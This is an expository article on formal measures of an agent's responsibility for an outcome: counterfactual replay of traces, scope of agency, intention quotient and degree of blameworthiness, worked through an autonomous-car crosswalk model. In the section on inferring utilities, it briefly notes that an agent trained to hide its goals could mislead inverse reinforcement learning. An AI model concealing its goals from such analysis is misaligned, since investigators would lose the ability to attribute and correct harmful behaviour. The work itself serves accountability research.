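# Measuring how much an agent brought about an outcome: agency and actual causation over traces of states and actions

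## Traces, policies and causal models

Theories of actual causation concern which particular events brought about an outcome. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, distinguishes them from theories of general causation, which concern claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". A claim of actual causation might be that faulty brakes caused an accident and the rain did not. Courts need such claims to assign fault. Most recent definitions use counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened had something been different, and go back to the philosopher David Lewis's work of 1973. Computer scientists now apply the same ideas to software agents that act through many steps. They have also added measures of how much control an agent had over an outcome, which is related to causation but distinct from it.

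*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) studies an autonomous car that approaches a crosswalk in cold weather. The slippery road makes the brakes less effective, and a parked truck blocks the car's view. A pedestrian starts to cross and the car hits them. An investigator might have a log of the car's position, speed and action at every step.

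The investigator might ask three questions. The first is how much the car's choices could affect the chance of a collision. On a bad enough surface, every way of driving ends in a collision about equally often, so the choices hardly matter. The second is whether a particular action, such as coasting a second too long, caused this collision. Even a car that usually has plenty of control may meet a pedestrian whom earlier braking would not have saved. If the action did cause the collision, the third question is how much it contributed compared with the ice, the truck and the pedestrian. The log may not contain enough information to answer any of these questions. It records that the car coasted, but not whether the tyres would have gripped if the car had braked.

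### States, actions and policies

A state describes the situation at one moment, including everything the agent can use in deciding what to do. An action is something the agent can do in that state. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. If earlier history does matter, the modeller must include the relevant part in the state.

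The crosswalk model of Cano Córdoba and colleagues has about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions. Each state combines the car's position and speed (0 to 5 metres per second) with the pedestrian's position and fixed facts about the run, such as how slippery the road is and whether the truck is there. The car can brake, accelerate or coast. On dry road, braking randomly reduces the speed by 1 or 2 metres per second; on a slippery stretch it may not reduce it at all. The pedestrian has no policy and moves at random, with a bias towards using the crosswalk and staying out of the car's way. Cano Córdoba and colleagues justify this by arguing that, for the car, it makes no difference whether other people's movements are chosen or random, provided the probabilities are accurate. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent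 Systems*, give each of two cars that meet at a snowy junction its own strategy, because they want to divide responsibility between them.

A model small enough to solve by hand will do for the definitions. Let the car start *far* from the crosswalk. It then arrives either *fast* or *slow*, and the run ends in *hit* or *clear*. In each of the first three states the car can brake or coast, with these invented probabilities:

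| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| far | brake | slow 0.8, fast 0.2 |
| far | coast | fast 1 |
| fast | brake | hit 0.6, clear 0.4 |
| fast | coast | hit 0.9, clear 0.1 |
| slow | brake | hit 0.1, clear 0.9 |
| slow | coast | hit 0.3, clear 0.7 |

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. With two actions and three states, there are eight possible policies. In this example, the car runs the "late braker" policy: coast when far, brake on arrival. A trace is the record of one run, which here is "far, coast, fast, brake, hit". Cano Córdoba and colleagues keep only the states in their traces. This loses no information if the investigator has the policy and the policy never randomises, because the actions then follow from the states.

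### How likely the outcome was

Once a policy settles the action in every state, only chance is left, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which each state leads to others with known probabilities. A probabilistic model checker is a program that computes probabilities in such models, among them the probability of ever reaching a chosen set of states. It solves one equation per state. The value V(s) is 1 for a state in the chosen set and 0 for a state from which the set is out of reach. For any other state, under a policy π,

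V(s) = Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the average of their values, weighted by how likely each one is. For the late braker V(fast) is 0.6, and since coasting leads to *fast* with certainty, V(far) is 0.6 as well.

To find the highest probability that any policy could give, replace the policy's action by whichever action makes the sum largest:

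V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′).

Taking the minimum instead gives the lowest risk. In the small model, coasting on arrival is riskier than braking at either speed, so the maximum is 0.9 from *fast* and 0.3 from *slow*. From *far*, braking then gives 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42 and coasting gives 0.9, so Pmax(far) = 0.9. The safest car brakes on arrival, with a risk of 0.6 from *fast* and 0.1 from *slow*. From *far*, braking then gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20 and coasting gives 0.6, so Pmin(far) = 0.20. The late braker's risk of 0.6 lies between Pmin(far) and Pmax(far).

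This calculation doesn't require listing the policies one by one, so it still works on a model with 120,000 states. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) uses a much broader definition of policies, which can randomise and depend on the whole path so far. But a policy with one fixed action per state is enough to achieve the optimal probability of reaching a target.

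A single backward pass is not enough for larger models, because they contain loops. In an example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a robot on a grid that tries to move east succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays where it is. Value iteration, the method most tools use, starts with 1 for the target and 0 everywhere else, then applies the equations repeatedly. If the robot keeps trying to go east, the estimated probability that it reaches the next cell goes from 0.6 to 0.84 to 0.936 and continues towards 1. The estimates approach the true value from below, so the size of the underestimate depends on when the program stops.

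Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, show how large the error can get, using the model checker Storm on a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The full game has about 22,500 states, and the best policy wins with probability 0.6314. When the precision setting is loosened from 0.000001 to 0.1, Storm returns 0.5815. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes a remedy, which is to run a second iteration downwards from 1. On suitably prepared models, the true value then always lies between the two results. Volk and colleagues also compare a given policy with the best available one, as an investigator would need to. The best policy for winning the game picks all the cherries in time with probability 0.77, while the best policy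 for picking the cherries does so with probability 0.91.

A maximum or minimum depends on the set of policies it is taken over, and the mathematics does not determine which set is right. A car that never moves hits nobody, so allowing that policy would give a minimum of zero, which is of little use. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore leave out policies that stop the car while no pedestrian is within 15 metres. If such a restriction amounts to a ban on certain actions in certain states, it adds no computation, because one can delete the banned actions and solve the smaller model. But it can change the results considerably. Suppose braking while *far* counts as unreasonable, because the truck hides the pedestrian and nobody brakes for a road that looks empty. Then Pmin(far) rises from 0.20 to 0.60, and the late braker, which looked middling, is as safe as any policy left in the set.

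### From a decision process to a causal model

The quantities so far describe policies and many possible runs. A question about one action on one occasion needs a different kind of model. A structural causal model (SCM) has exogenous variables, which get their values from outside the model, and endogenous variables, which each have an equation that sets their value from the other variables. In Halpern's example, X = U + Y, so if U is 2 and Y is 3, X is 5. The equation sets only the value of X, so it does not imply that Y gets its value from X − U.

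A context is one setting of all the background variables. As long as the equations contain no cycles, a context determines every other variable, because solving the equations in order, from causes to effects, gives exactly one solution. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing that variable's equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. The usual notation is X ← x, or do(X = x). Intervening differs from observing. A log showing that a car braked is some evidence about the circumstances, for instance that a pedestrian was in view. Setting the action to "brake" provides no such evidence, because the action no longer depends on its usual causes.

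Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, showed that one can always write a decision process under a given policy in this form. The method is to move the randomness out of the transitions and into background variables. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, write the result as

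Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ) and Aₜ = π(Sₜ).

Here Sₜ and Aₜ are the state and action at step t, and f is a fixed, deterministic function. The noise variable Uₜ contains all the randomness at step t. Later steps never affect earlier ones, so the causal model has no cycles.

Two noise variables, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, are enough for the small car model. U₁ represents ice on the approach. If the car brakes while *far*, it arrives *slow* when U₁ is at most 0.8 and *fast* otherwise. If it coasts, it arrives *fast* whatever U₁ is. U₂ represents luck at the crosswalk. The car hits the pedestrian when U₂ is at most h, the table's probability of a hit for that state and action (0.6 for braking when *fast*, 0.1 for braking when *slow*). Averaged over the noise, these equations reproduce the table's probabilities exactly. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal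 Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) uses this threshold form for outcomes with two values. This form assumes that a low U₂ is bad luck at every speed and for every action.

*Causal Agent Replay (2026)* applies the same construction to language-model agents instead of vehicles. The state is everything the language model bases its decisions on (its instructions, tool descriptions and the message history), the language model is the policy, and the environment returns the results of tool calls.

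### Rerunning one trace

The recorded trace was far, coast, fast, brake, hit. Would the car have hit the pedestrian if it had braked while still far away? The standard procedure for answering this has three steps, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the noise from what happened. Coasting leads to *fast* whatever the ice is like, so the log carries no information about U₁, which could still be anything from 0 to 1. The second transition does carry information. Braking when *fast* ended in a hit, and that happens only if U₂ is at most 0.6. So U₂ lies between 0 and 0.6, with every value in that range equally likely.

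2. Change the action. Replace the equation for the first action by the constant "brake". The second action keeps its equation, so the car still follows its policy from whatever state it now reaches. Copying the later actions from the log would answer another question, although here the policy brakes on arrival in any case.

3. Recompute the rest with the inferred noise. With probability 0.8 the car slows down. It then brakes at *slow* and hits the pedestrian only if U₂ is at most 0.1, which has probability 1/6 now that U₂ cannot exceed 0.6. With probability 0.2 the early braking has no effect, the car arrives *fast*, and the collision happens exactly as before. The total is 0.8 × 1/6 + 0.2 × 1 = 1/3.

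As a check, we can run the same steps with the action unchanged, which gives the recorded collision probability 1. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) has a three-state example of the same result, in which a transition with an ordinary probability of 0.4 gets counterfactual probability 1 for the state and action that actually produced it.

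The transition probabilities alone, without the noise, give a different number. Under them, a car that brakes while *far* and again on arrival hits the pedestrian with probability 0.20. That figure is right for a future car but too low for this one, because the log shows bad luck at the crosswalk, and some of it would have affected a slower car too. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models (2026)* makes the same distinction between what usually happens after an action and what would have happened in a particular episode. Other episodes in which a driver braked early may have had different ice and pedestrians, so a comparison with them changes more than the action. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, conclude that an MDP is enough for predicting future states and designing policies but not for counterfactual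 predictions. Its transition function contains only frequencies, so it does not represent the luck of a single run, which one would need to hold fixed while changing the action.

The figures 1/3 and 0.20 are consistent. Over many runs, the late braker hits 60% of the time, and early braking would still have led to a hit in a third of those runs. In the other 40%, which end in *clear*, U₂ is above 0.6, so early braking would have ended in *clear* as well. The overall probability of a hit under early braking is therefore 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.20. Buesing and colleagues prove that, in general, counterfactual probabilities averaged over the runs that the model produces equal the ordinary probabilities under the intervention.

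The figure of one third depends on the threshold equation. Several causal models can fit the same MDP, and if the slow approach had its own noise variable, the table would stay the same but the answer would fall to 0.28.

### The but-for test

Under the law's but-for test, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Oberst and Sontag note that medical malpractice cases depend on this test, since the patient has to show that proper care would have avoided the injury. In Halpern's formal version, for a causal model M and a context u, X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome φ when X = x and φ both actually happened, and there is some other value x′ such that φ does not happen after the intervention X ← x′ in the same context. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla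 and Radanovic, 2022) extends the test to a set of actions changed together, provided that no smaller set would be enough.

In a known context, the test gives a yes or no answer. Suppose the investigator measures the ice, reconstructs the pedestrian's movements and finds that U₁ = 0.5 and U₂ = 0.3. The car coasted, arrived *fast*, braked, and hit the pedestrian because 0.3 is below 0.6. If the first action is changed to "brake", the car arrives *slow* because 0.5 is below 0.8, and the pedestrian gets away because 0.3 is above 0.1. Coasting was therefore a but-for cause of the collision. It would not have been one if U₂ had been 0.05, because the car would have hit the pedestrian at either speed, or if U₁ had been 0.9, because the car would have arrived *fast* even after braking early.

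An investigator who has only the log knows only which contexts fit it. Coasting passes the but-for test when U₁ is at most 0.8 and U₂ is above 0.1, which has probability 0.8 × 5/6 = 2/3 given the log. Pearl calls this the probability of necessity. A value of 2/3 gives some support to the claim that coasting caused the collision but falls well short of establishing it. The car's second action, braking on arrival, was not a but-for cause in any context that fits the log. Had the car coasted then instead, it would still have hit the pedestrian for any U₂ up to 0.9, and U₂ was at most 0.6.

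Halpern proves that any single event that passes the but-for test is also a cause under all three versions of the more elaborate definition that grew out of his work with Pearl. Failing the test is weaker evidence that an event was not a cause, because an event also fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome without it.

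## How much control an agent had and how it used it

Logicians first treated control as all-or-nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* credits Brian Chellas with the first clearly semantic treatment of action, in 1969. Nuel Belnap and his collaborators developed one of today's main approaches, the logic of "seeing to it that", or stit. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, restates ideas he and Michael Perloff published in 1988. The operator "sees to it that" turns a sentence such as "the car stops" into "the driver sees to it that the car stops". The new sentence includes the agent and the result but not the means, so Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018), in *Action theories*, class stit among the theories that identify an action with its result.

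Stit theory represents time as a tree. Several futures branch off from a moment, and a history is one complete path through the tree. An agent's choice rules out some of the histories that run through the moment and leaves the rest open. Chance and other agents then decide which of the remaining histories comes about. In the version that Belnap and Horty (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, study, an agent sees to it that φ when two conditions hold:

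- φ is true on every history that the choice leaves open.
- φ is false on at least one history that was open before the choice.

The first condition demands a guarantee. Without the second, everyone would constantly be seeing to it that the sun rises.

In the small car model, coasting while *far* leads to *fast* on every history, but braking leads to *slow* on only some. A car that coasts therefore sees to it that it arrives fast. A car that brakes doesn't see to it that it arrives slow, because ice can keep it from slowing down. The operator also covers omissions. An agent refrains from seeing to an outcome when it sees to it that it does not see to that outcome. A braking car refrains from seeing to it that it arrives fast, even in a run where ice makes it arrive fast.

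No policy in the model makes a hit certain, so under this logic the car never sees to it that it hits the pedestrian, whether it coasts all the way (a risk of 0.9) or brakes twice (a risk of 0.20). The agent's choice must also guarantee the outcome whatever other agents do, which is rarely possible in traffic. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add that they expect the logic to have difficulty with standard examples of causation because it lacks counterfactuals.

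### Scope of agency and the intention quotient

Cano Córdoba and colleagues do not start from stit, but their two measures work like graded versions of its conditions. Let Pπ(s) be the probability of the outcome under the agent's own policy, which lies between the lowest and highest available, Pmin(s) and Pmax(s). The scope of agency is

σ(s) = Pmax(s) − Pmin(s),

and the intention quotient is

ρ(s) = (Pπ(s) − Pmin(s)) / (Pmax(s) − Pmin(s)).

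A scope of 1 means the agent could have made the outcome either certain or impossible, and a scope of 0 means the outcome is equally likely under every available policy. The quotient is 0 for a policy that makes the outcome as unlikely as possible and 1 for one that makes it as likely as possible.

The car at *far* has a scope of 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. If it arrives *fast*, only 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 is left. Three policies compare as follows:

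| Policy | Pπ(far) | ρ(far) | Pπ(fast) | ρ(fast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always brake | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Late braker | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Always coast | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |

The stit conditions can be translated into these terms by treating a whole policy as one choice. In a model without endless loops, the guarantee means that Pπ(s) = 1, and the second condition means that Pmin(s) is below 1. Pmax(s) is then also 1, so the quotient is 1 and the scope is above zero. But a quotient of 1 and a scope above zero do not imply the guarantee. The car that always coasts has a quotient of 1, yet one run in ten ends without a collision.

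The quotient describes the policy's whole future from a state, not only the action it takes there. The late braker's 0.57 at *far* reflects both the bad decision to coast and the good decision that follows. To judge the coasting alone, an investigator needs a different calculation, such as comparing coasting with braking while holding the later policy fixed.

The formula divides by the scope, so the quotient is undefined when the scope is zero and unreliable when it is tiny. Suppose Pmin is 0.50 and both Pπ and Pmax are 0.51. The quotient is 1, the same as for a car that always coasts, although the policy has raised the risk by only one percentage point. An error of 0.005 in Pπ would change the quotient by 0.5. This is one reason to report the quotient and the scope together. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that develops the method further, treats the quotient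 as the amount of evidence for intention and the scope as the level of confidence in it. The scope is not a statistical confidence level, and a scope of 0.9 does not make a judgement about intention 90% likely to be right.

### From one state to a whole trace

An accident log contains many states, and the agent's control usually changes from one to the next. Cano Córdoba and colleagues define the scope of a trace τ as the plain average over its states,

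σ(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ σ(s),

where |τ| is the number of states. For the quotient they use a weighted average, in which each state counts in proportion to its scope:

ρ(τ) = Σ σ(s)ρ(s) / Σ σ(s).

Multiplying a state's quotient by its scope cancels the denominator of the quotient, so σ(s)ρ(s) = Pπ(s) − Pmin(s). The weighted average is therefore

ρ(τ) = Σ (Pπ(s) − Pmin(s)) / Σ σ(s).

The numerator adds up the risk above the minimum at each state under the agent's policy, and the denominator adds up the most risk above the minimum that was possible at each state. The second form also solves the problem of states with zero scope, because they add nothing to either sum.

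Here is an example with three states:

| State | Pmin | Pπ | Pmax | σ | Pπ − Pmin | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Sum | | | | 1.50 | 1.30 | |

The scope of the trace is 1.50/3 = 0.50, and its quotient is 1.30/1.50, or about 0.87. An investigator would then compare both numbers with cut-offs set in advance.

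The weights matter more if the agent changes course at the end. Suppose its policy at state 3 gives the lowest possible risk, 0.85, so that the quotient there drops from 1 to 0. An unweighted average of the three quotients would fall from 0.90 to 0.57. The weighted average falls only from 0.87 to 0.80, because the agent could hardly affect the result by then. Cano Córdoba discusses a trace with the same pattern and calls the final change too little and too late to exonerate the agent.

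The plain average for the scope is harder to defend because it depends on which states the investigator includes, even when the extra states carry no information about the agent. The traces of Cano Córdoba and colleagues end in the outcome itself, where the probability is 1 under every policy and the scope is therefore zero. Adding such a state to the example lowers the average scope from 0.50 to 1.50/4 = 0.375 and leaves the quotient at 0.87. For the late braker's trace of *far*, *fast* and *hit*, the average scope is 0.50 without the last state and 0.33 with it, while the quotient is 0.40 both times. If a cut-off lay between the two values, including the last state would change the verdict. The same problem arises when a log begins long before the agent could affect anything. Using the largest scope along the trace would avoid this problem but would ignore how long the control lasted.

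Both formulas also work for sets of states that are not traces. Cano Córdoba suggests using all states within some distance of the outcome, for example to study how a car behaves towards a wall using only states where the wall is nearby. This describes the agent's behaviour in general, but the states actually visited are more relevant to a particular accident.

### Combined goals, avoidance and commitment

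In the thesis, an investigator can describe the outcome with a Boolean formula, which combines labels on states using "and", "or" and "not". For instance, "collision and not horn sounded" picks out the states with a collision in which the car has not used its horn. The scope and quotient then refer to the probability of reaching such a state. These formulas describe the state a run reaches, not the order of events on the way there. To ask about a car that first sped up and then hit someone, the modeller would have to record the speeding up in the state.

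Cano Córdoba also proves that the scope is the same for avoiding an outcome as for reaching it, and that the quotient changes from ρ to 1 − ρ. This is because the highest probability of avoiding a collision is 1 minus the lowest probability of having one, and the lowest probability of avoiding it is 1 minus the highest probability of having one. At *far*, the late braker has a quotient of 0.57 towards hitting the pedestrian and 0.43 towards not hitting them.

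The quotient of an indifferent agent depends on which actions are available, so it is not always 0.5. Suppose an agent has ten actions, nine of which certainly cause the outcome and one of which certainly prevents it. An agent that picks at random causes the outcome with probability 0.9, so its quotient is 0.9. If nine actions prevented the outcome and one caused it, the same agent's quotient would be 0.1. The value for an indifferent agent therefore has to be calculated separately for each model.

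Neither average distinguishes an agent that pursued the outcome steadily from one whose behaviour fluctuated. Many theories of intention require commitment. In the account of Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque (1990), an agent keeps a persistent goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is out of reach. Cano Córdoba replaces these beliefs with probabilities. Given two thresholds δB and δI between 0 and 1, an agent is committed to an outcome along a trace s₁, …, sₙ if there is some step k such that, for every state sᵢ from step k onwards,

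if Pmax(sᵢ) > δB and Pmin(sᵢ) < 1 − δB, then ρ(sᵢ) ≥ δI.

The two conditions after "if" limit the test to states where the outcome is still open. The agent may give up when Pmax is very low or turn to something else when Pmin is very high, but its quotient must be high in every other state. With δB = 0.1 and δI = 0.8, the agent in the three-state example is committed from the first state, since its quotients are 0.875, 0.833 and 1. If its quotient at state 3 had been 0, it would have failed the test, because Pmin was 0.85 there and the outcome still counted as open. With δB = 0.2, it would have passed even with that quotient, because the outcome would count as practically certain at a Pmin of 0.85.

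As written, the definition is too easy to satisfy because k can be the last step in the trace. If the trace ends in the outcome, Pmin is 1 in the last state, so the outcome is no longer open and the requirement holds automatically. Every agent whose trace ends in a collision therefore counts as committed to colliding, including the late braker, whose quotient was 0 when it arrived at the crosswalk. A simple fix is to report the earliest k that satisfies the definition and the number of open states after it. The earliest k is the first state for the car that always coasts and the collision itself for the late braker at δI = 0.8.

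### Degree of blameworthiness

The scope and the quotient use the true probabilities, even if the agent could not have known them, and treat all available policies as equally reasonable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead start from the agent's epistemic state, which consists of the causal models and contexts the agent considers possible, a probability for each before it acts, and a utility function that assigns a value to each way things could turn out.

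For an action a, an alternative a′ and an outcome φ, they define

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′)),

which is how much more likely the outcome is under the action than under the alternative. They then reduce this number if the alternative was expensive. Let c(a) be the expected cost of an action, meaning the utility lost through its effort, danger, time or emotional strain. The modeller decides which effects count as costs. The degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is

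db(a, a′, φ) = δ · (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N.

N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes cost matter less. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the largest value that any alternative gives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner motivate the cost term with the example of a man who could save another only by giving up his own life. Doing nothing raises the probability of the other's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame him.

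Their framework allows whole strategies in place of single actions, so it applies to the late braker, which hits the pedestrian with probability 0.60. Suppose that its passenger loses nothing under this policy, that always braking costs 2 units of utility, and that cancelling the trip costs 8:

| Alternative | Risk | δ | Cost | db if N = 10 | db if N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always brake | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
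| Cancel the trip | 0 | 0.60 | 8 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

When N is 10, the degree of blameworthiness is 0.32 and the criticism is that the car should have braked earlier. When N is 100, it is 0.55 and the criticism is that the car should not have set out. Cano Córdoba and colleagues have to either include or exclude policies under which the agent hardly moves, whereas this measure includes them but gives them less weight. Choosing N is as much a matter of judgement as choosing the policies, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the size of the reduction is somewhat subjective.

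If costs are equal, the agent's probabilities are accurate, and both methods consider the same policies, then blameworthiness is Pπ − Pmin, which equals the scope multiplied by the quotient. For the late braker at *far*, this is 0.70 × 0.57 = 0.40. An agent can have low blameworthiness because it had little control or because it used its control well, and readers need the scope and the quotient separately to tell which.

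Blameworthiness applies to one outcome at a time. In one example, six people die if an agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five of them still die and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. If the two options have equal cost, an agent who does nothing has a degree of blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not excuse a drunk driver who sincerely believes an accident is unlikely, or a doctor who believes a drug is safe without having read the warnings. They would use the probabilities the doctor should have had after reading the literature. The blame formula accepts any distribution, so an investigator could compute blame twice, once from the agent's actual beliefs and once from the beliefs that reasonable care would have produced. A large gap between the results would indicate that the fault lay in how the agent, or its maker,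 gathered information.

In a case by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, an agent has less control over an outcome than he believes. Jones poisons Smith, unaware that a man called Black is watching and would have persuaded him to shoot Smith if he had not used the poison. If Black was certain to succeed, Smith dies in every open history, whatever Jones chooses at the start. Jones therefore did not deliberatively see to it that Smith died, and his scope of agency was zero. But Jones believed that Smith would live if he did not poison him, so his degree of blameworthiness is 1 if both choices had the same cost. If Jones had known about Black and been sure that Black would succeed, it would have been 0, even though Jones still intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result and point out that nobody is ever completely certain of such a thing. If Jones thinks Black has a 90% chance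 of success, his degree of blameworthiness is 0.1.

Jones's scope is zero in this story only if the persuasion is treated as part of the environment. If his later decision to shoot also belongs to his policy, he can choose a policy of refusing both times, and his scope is 1. Someone has to decide what belongs to the agent and what belongs to the environment before computing either measure.

Measuring each agent's blameworthiness separately can also understate the group's. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who together exhaust a fish stock. If each justifiably believes that the others will overfish whatever he does, he expects his own restraint to change nothing, and his degree of blameworthiness is close to 0. As a group they could have saved the stock, and their joint degree of blameworthiness is close to 1.

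### Aims and side effects

An agent can have a high intention quotient towards an outcome without aiming for it. Suppose two cars both coast all the way, one aiming to arrive on time and the other aiming to hit the pedestrian. Because they have the same policy, both have a quotient of 1 towards hitting the pedestrian in every state where the car has a choice. Both also have a quotient of 1 towards arriving fast. A policy can be the best possible one for several outcomes at once, and the quotient does not show which of them explains the behaviour.

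Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention does separate the two cars, because it uses their utilities. Roughly, an agent intends to affect something if it would have had no reason to act as it did had that thing been settled in advance. The formal definition fixes a set of outcome variables at the values they would have had under the action a, whatever the agent does. The agent intends to affect those variables by doing a if some alternative is then at least as good as a, and fixing a smaller set would not have been enough to make it so.

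Suppose the first car gains 10 units for arriving on time and loses 5 for a collision. Coasting always gets it there on time but carries a 0.9 risk of collision, so its expected value is 10 − 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Braking always makes it late and carries a 0.2 risk, so its expected value is −0.2 × 5 = −1. The car therefore coasts. If it were guaranteed to arrive on time either way, braking would be worth 10 − 1 = 9 and the car would brake, so it intended to affect its arrival time. If braking instead made the car late but carried the same 0.9 risk as coasting, it would be worth −4.5 and the car would still coast, so it did not intend to affect whether it collided.

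The second car gains 10 units for a collision, and time does not affect its payoff. Coasting is worth 9 units and braking is worth 2. If the collision were settled in advance, both would be worth 9 and coasting would have no advantage, so this car intended to affect the collision.

An agent can intend to affect something without intending what happens. A surgeon operates to affect whether a patient survives, but does not intend the death that sometimes follows. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an intended result must be one the agent considered possible, and that no other possible result may have a higher expected utility. The second car meets these conditions because its utility is highest for a hit.

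The definition uses sets of variables because an agent may have several reasons to act, each sufficient on its own. In another example, Louis plants a bomb and would be glad if either of two people at the table died. If one death were certain to happen anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other person. He would lose his motive only if both deaths were certain, so under the definition he intends both.

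The choice of variables in the model can change whether an agent counts as intending an outcome. In the "loop" version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a trolley onto a side track where it hits one man, and the impact stops it before it reaches five others. The agent counts as intending the impact but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each, and as intending the death if a single variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate when the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

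For a trained neural network, the larger problem is finding the utilities. Cano Córdoba suggests using inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from behaviour, to get a usable description of an agent whose workings are hidden. He also warns that an agent trained to hide its goals could mislead these methods. Even without deception, no method could distinguish the two coasting cars by their behaviour in the small model, because they behave identically there.

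A car in a hurry and a car that wants a collision might act differently in another situation. Suppose the car approaches before the pedestrian has stepped into the road. It can stop and wait, with no risk of a collision, drive through immediately, with a risk of 0.1, or slow down until the pedestrian is in the road and then accelerate, with a risk of 0.8. The car in a hurry drives through, so its quotient is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The car that wants a collision slows down first, so its quotient is 1. Cano Córdoba similarly argues that a harmful driver waits for the pedestrian to become vulnerable, whereas a reckless one pays no attention to the pedestrian. He expects recklessness and negligence to produce intermediate quotients, particularly in variations on the original scene. The quotient can distinguish haste from intent to harm only if the investigator finds situations in which they require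 different actions. The small model has no such situations, so haste alone gives a quotient of 1.

An agent can also have a low quotient even though it aims at the outcome. Cano Córdoba lists three reasons why such an agent may fall short of the best policy for that outcome: its training stopped too early, it was balancing several goals, or it learned in a model that differs from the real environment.

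### What the agent believed

The last of these reasons can also make an innocent agent look guilty. An MDP does not describe how the agent thinks the world responds to its actions. If a car was trained with its brake and accelerator connected correctly and they were then swapped, a policy that minimises collisions in the training world could maximise them in the real one. An investigator would find a quotient of 1 using the real MDP but 0 using the training MDP.

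Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car whose vision system confuses 30 and 80 on speed signs, so it accelerates to 80 in a 30 km/h zone. Its behaviour alone gives evidence of intentional speeding, and only in the zones where speeding is most serious. But inspecting its internal beliefs would show that it was trying to drive at the speed limit.

He accepts this as a limitation but defends the method. He argues that, for other road users, a car that systematically speeds in slow zones is functionally equivalent to one that speeds on purpose. This is a good argument for taking the car off the road but a weaker one about intent, because the two cars need different repairs and reflect differently on their makers. The first car needs a better vision system, whereas someone gave the second a harmful objective. The equivalence can also end when conditions change. If someone replaced the misread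 signs with ones the camera could read, only the first car would slow down.

### What the agent could have done

The scope and the quotient both depend on which policies are available to the agent. Adding a more harmful policy raises Pmax, which increases the scope and lowers the agent's quotient, because its own policy is now further from the worst one. Removing the safest policies raises Pmin, which reduces both the scope and the quotient. For instance, the earlier ban on braking while *far* cuts the late braker's scope there from 0.70 to 0.30 and its quotient from 0.57 to 0, although the car's behaviour hasn't changed.

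Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner encounter the same problem with a man who acts with a gun to his head. Under their definition, an intended action requires at least one alternative, so if complying is his only possible action, he did not intend it. If refusing and dying also counts as an option, he intended to comply.

Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield, in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* (2026), propose a stricter test of what an agent could have done. They note that an intervention in a causal model can wrongly suggest that an agent could have prevented an outcome. Suppose a person can abort a dangerous process only if an alarm sounds and there is enough time to react. The alarm sounds, but there is too little time, and the bad outcome follows. Setting the variable "person aborts" to true prevents the outcome in the model, but the person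 had no way to make that variable true. It is more useful to ask why there was so little time, and so to examine the speed of the automation or the design of the warning.

Their remedy leaves the structural equations as they are and adds a description of what each agent can do:

- Each agent controls only certain variables.
- Each action has a cost, which the agent pays from a limited store of resources such as time, money or permissions.
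- Each action has a gate, a condition that must hold before the agent can take it. The gate can depend on what the agent observes, but not on facts hidden from it.

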